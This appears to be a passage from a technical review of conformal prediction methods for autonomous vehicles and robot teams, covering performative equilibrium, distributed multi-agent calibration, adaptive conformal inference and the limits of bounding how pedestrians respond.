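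With three vehicles and no retraining of the predictor, the method met its stopping rule in round 4 with 11.0% of positions outside the margin, slightly above the target. When the researchers continued, the margins began to change again, so a small change between rounds doesn't prove that behaviour has settled. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) estimates that if the process stops with the predictor $\varepsilon$ away from the stable point, and people's sensitivity is $L$, coverage can fall short by an amount of order $L\varepsilon$, in addition to the usual sampling error.

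### Robots that affect each other

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method with an allowance to teams in which one robot's margin affects the paths of the others. Robots on the same mission influence each other, so their errors aren't independent. The extended method therefore reduces each mission to one score for each class of robot. For example, if one of five robots may exceed its margin, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors.

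The robots find the right quantile of these scores by exchanging messages with their neighbours. They can stop early because the procedure never returns a number below the true quantile, though stopping early may make the margin wider than necessary. They then add an allowance for the change in margins. If no margin satisfies the inequality, they return to a conservative starting margin. Coverage meets the target after every update, with a chosen confidence, provided the limit on sensitivity is correct and the conservative margin is always safe.

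Twenty pedestrians who cross together in front of an AV influence each other, so they should count as one observation, just as all the robots in one mission do. Huang and colleagues instead pooled the errors of everyone in a simulated crowd as if those errors were exchangeable.

In a simulation of six drones carrying a load, Cherenson and Panagou derived sensitivities of 0.106 and 0.324 for the two classes of drone from the drones' governing equations. Final coverage was 99.9% and 96.1%, and the target was 90%. In another simulation, 24 ground robots and drones moved in formation around obstacles, with 300 missions per round. Coverage stayed above 90% with the allowance, but without it fell below 90% after the first update.

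The sensitivities in the formation test were 9.4 and 10.3. At these values, a margin can move less than a tenth of the way to the measured quantile in each round. If a margin needs to grow, the inequality has no solution, so the robots have to return to the starting margin. The researchers designed every robot whose responses mattered, and no humans took part.

### Adjusting the margin while driving

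Online methods need no limit on how people respond, because they adjust the margin after each forecast. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the basic version. It keeps a working value $\alpha_t$ in place of the fixed $\alpha$ and updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.001. The long-run share of misses therefore approaches 10%, however people behave, even if their habits change. Starting from $\alpha_1=0.1$, the share is certain to be within 1 percentage point of the target after about 9,100 forecasts.

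This guarantee does not apply to any particular encounter. An AV could succeed in 9,000 forecasts on quiet roads, fail in 1,000 at busy crosswalks, and still meet its 10% failure target. The AV can also detect that the margin is too narrow only after people have gone beyond it.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applied this approach to robot navigation, and Huang and colleagues compared two versions of it with their own interaction-aware method. When the robot replanned at every step among ten simulated people, the more cautious version had 96% coverage and the interaction-aware method had 90%, but the robot took 13.0 seconds to reach its goal with the cautious version and 11.3 seconds with the interaction-aware method. When the robot carried out five steps at a time among five people, the cautious version's coverage fell below 75% in a notable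 number of scenes. Huang and colleagues attributed this to too little data from so few people.

### Could a developer bound people's responses in real traffic?

The per-round guarantees are only as good as the limit on people's responses. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for $\beta$, but its value grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. For their car and pedestrian, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 190 if the two always stay at least the required 0.8 apart. A change of 0.1 in the car's speed would require an allowance of about 19, although avoiding the car could move the pedestrian by at most 5 over the whole run.

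They suggest estimating the limit from data instead, by trying a range of margins and taking the steepest change in people's paths. In traffic, this would mean driving near real pedestrians with margins that might be too narrow.

Yes-or-no decisions pose a more basic problem. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the vehicle is at least 3 seconds away and otherwise waits. A tiny change in the vehicle's speed can shift their path by several metres, so no finite $\beta$ works for arbitrarily small changes. A developer could instead base the margin on a physical limit, such as the 7.5 metres that someone walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover in 5 seconds. But a margin that wide would often leave the vehicle unable to move, as in the freezing robot problem.

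Another approach reweights the old errors to match the new policy. If human drivers braked in 30% of encounters and the AV will brake in 90%, errors from encounters with braking count three times as much, and the others count one-seventh as much. This approach doesn't require a limit on how people respond, but the recordings must include every action the AV might take and everything that influenced the drivers' choices. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the quantities needed for such corrections are hard to evaluate in practice, especially with many variables.

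A target of 90% is also far too low for a road, where an AV may meet hundreds of pedestrians a day. For 95% confidence in the calibration, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' formula requires at least 150 encounters a round to reach 90% coverage and about 150 million to reach 99.99%. The more exact calculation that Cherenson and Panagou use reduces the 150 million to about 30,000. A large fleet could record that many crossings, but the guarantee would cover only crossings of the same kind as those recorded.

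Long-run adaptation breaks the guarantee in a different way. The allowance depends on how much the vehicle's plan changes, so it is zero when the plan stays the same, even if people's habits change. Suppose the margin in the example has settled at 1.5 metres, and people learn to walk closer, which adds 5 centimetres a month to the margin needed. After six months the vehicle needs 1.8 metres, although its policy never changed. Monthly recalibration would keep the shortfall to a few centimetres, unless something like a popular video changed people's habits in a week. To restore the guarantee, the developer would need a second allowance for how fast habits can change, but there seems to be no measurement to base it on.

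In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that road users' behaviour may change with traffic density, visibility and social norms. Their method uses a generative model of people's behaviour and widens the margin to allow for the model's errors. They tested it in the ORCA simulator, whose simulated people don't form habits.

Habits could also make the conservative starting margin unsafe, though Cherenson and Panagou assume it is safe in every round. If an AV returns to this margin, its widest, whenever it is unsure, people may learn that it gives way and step out in front of it more often.
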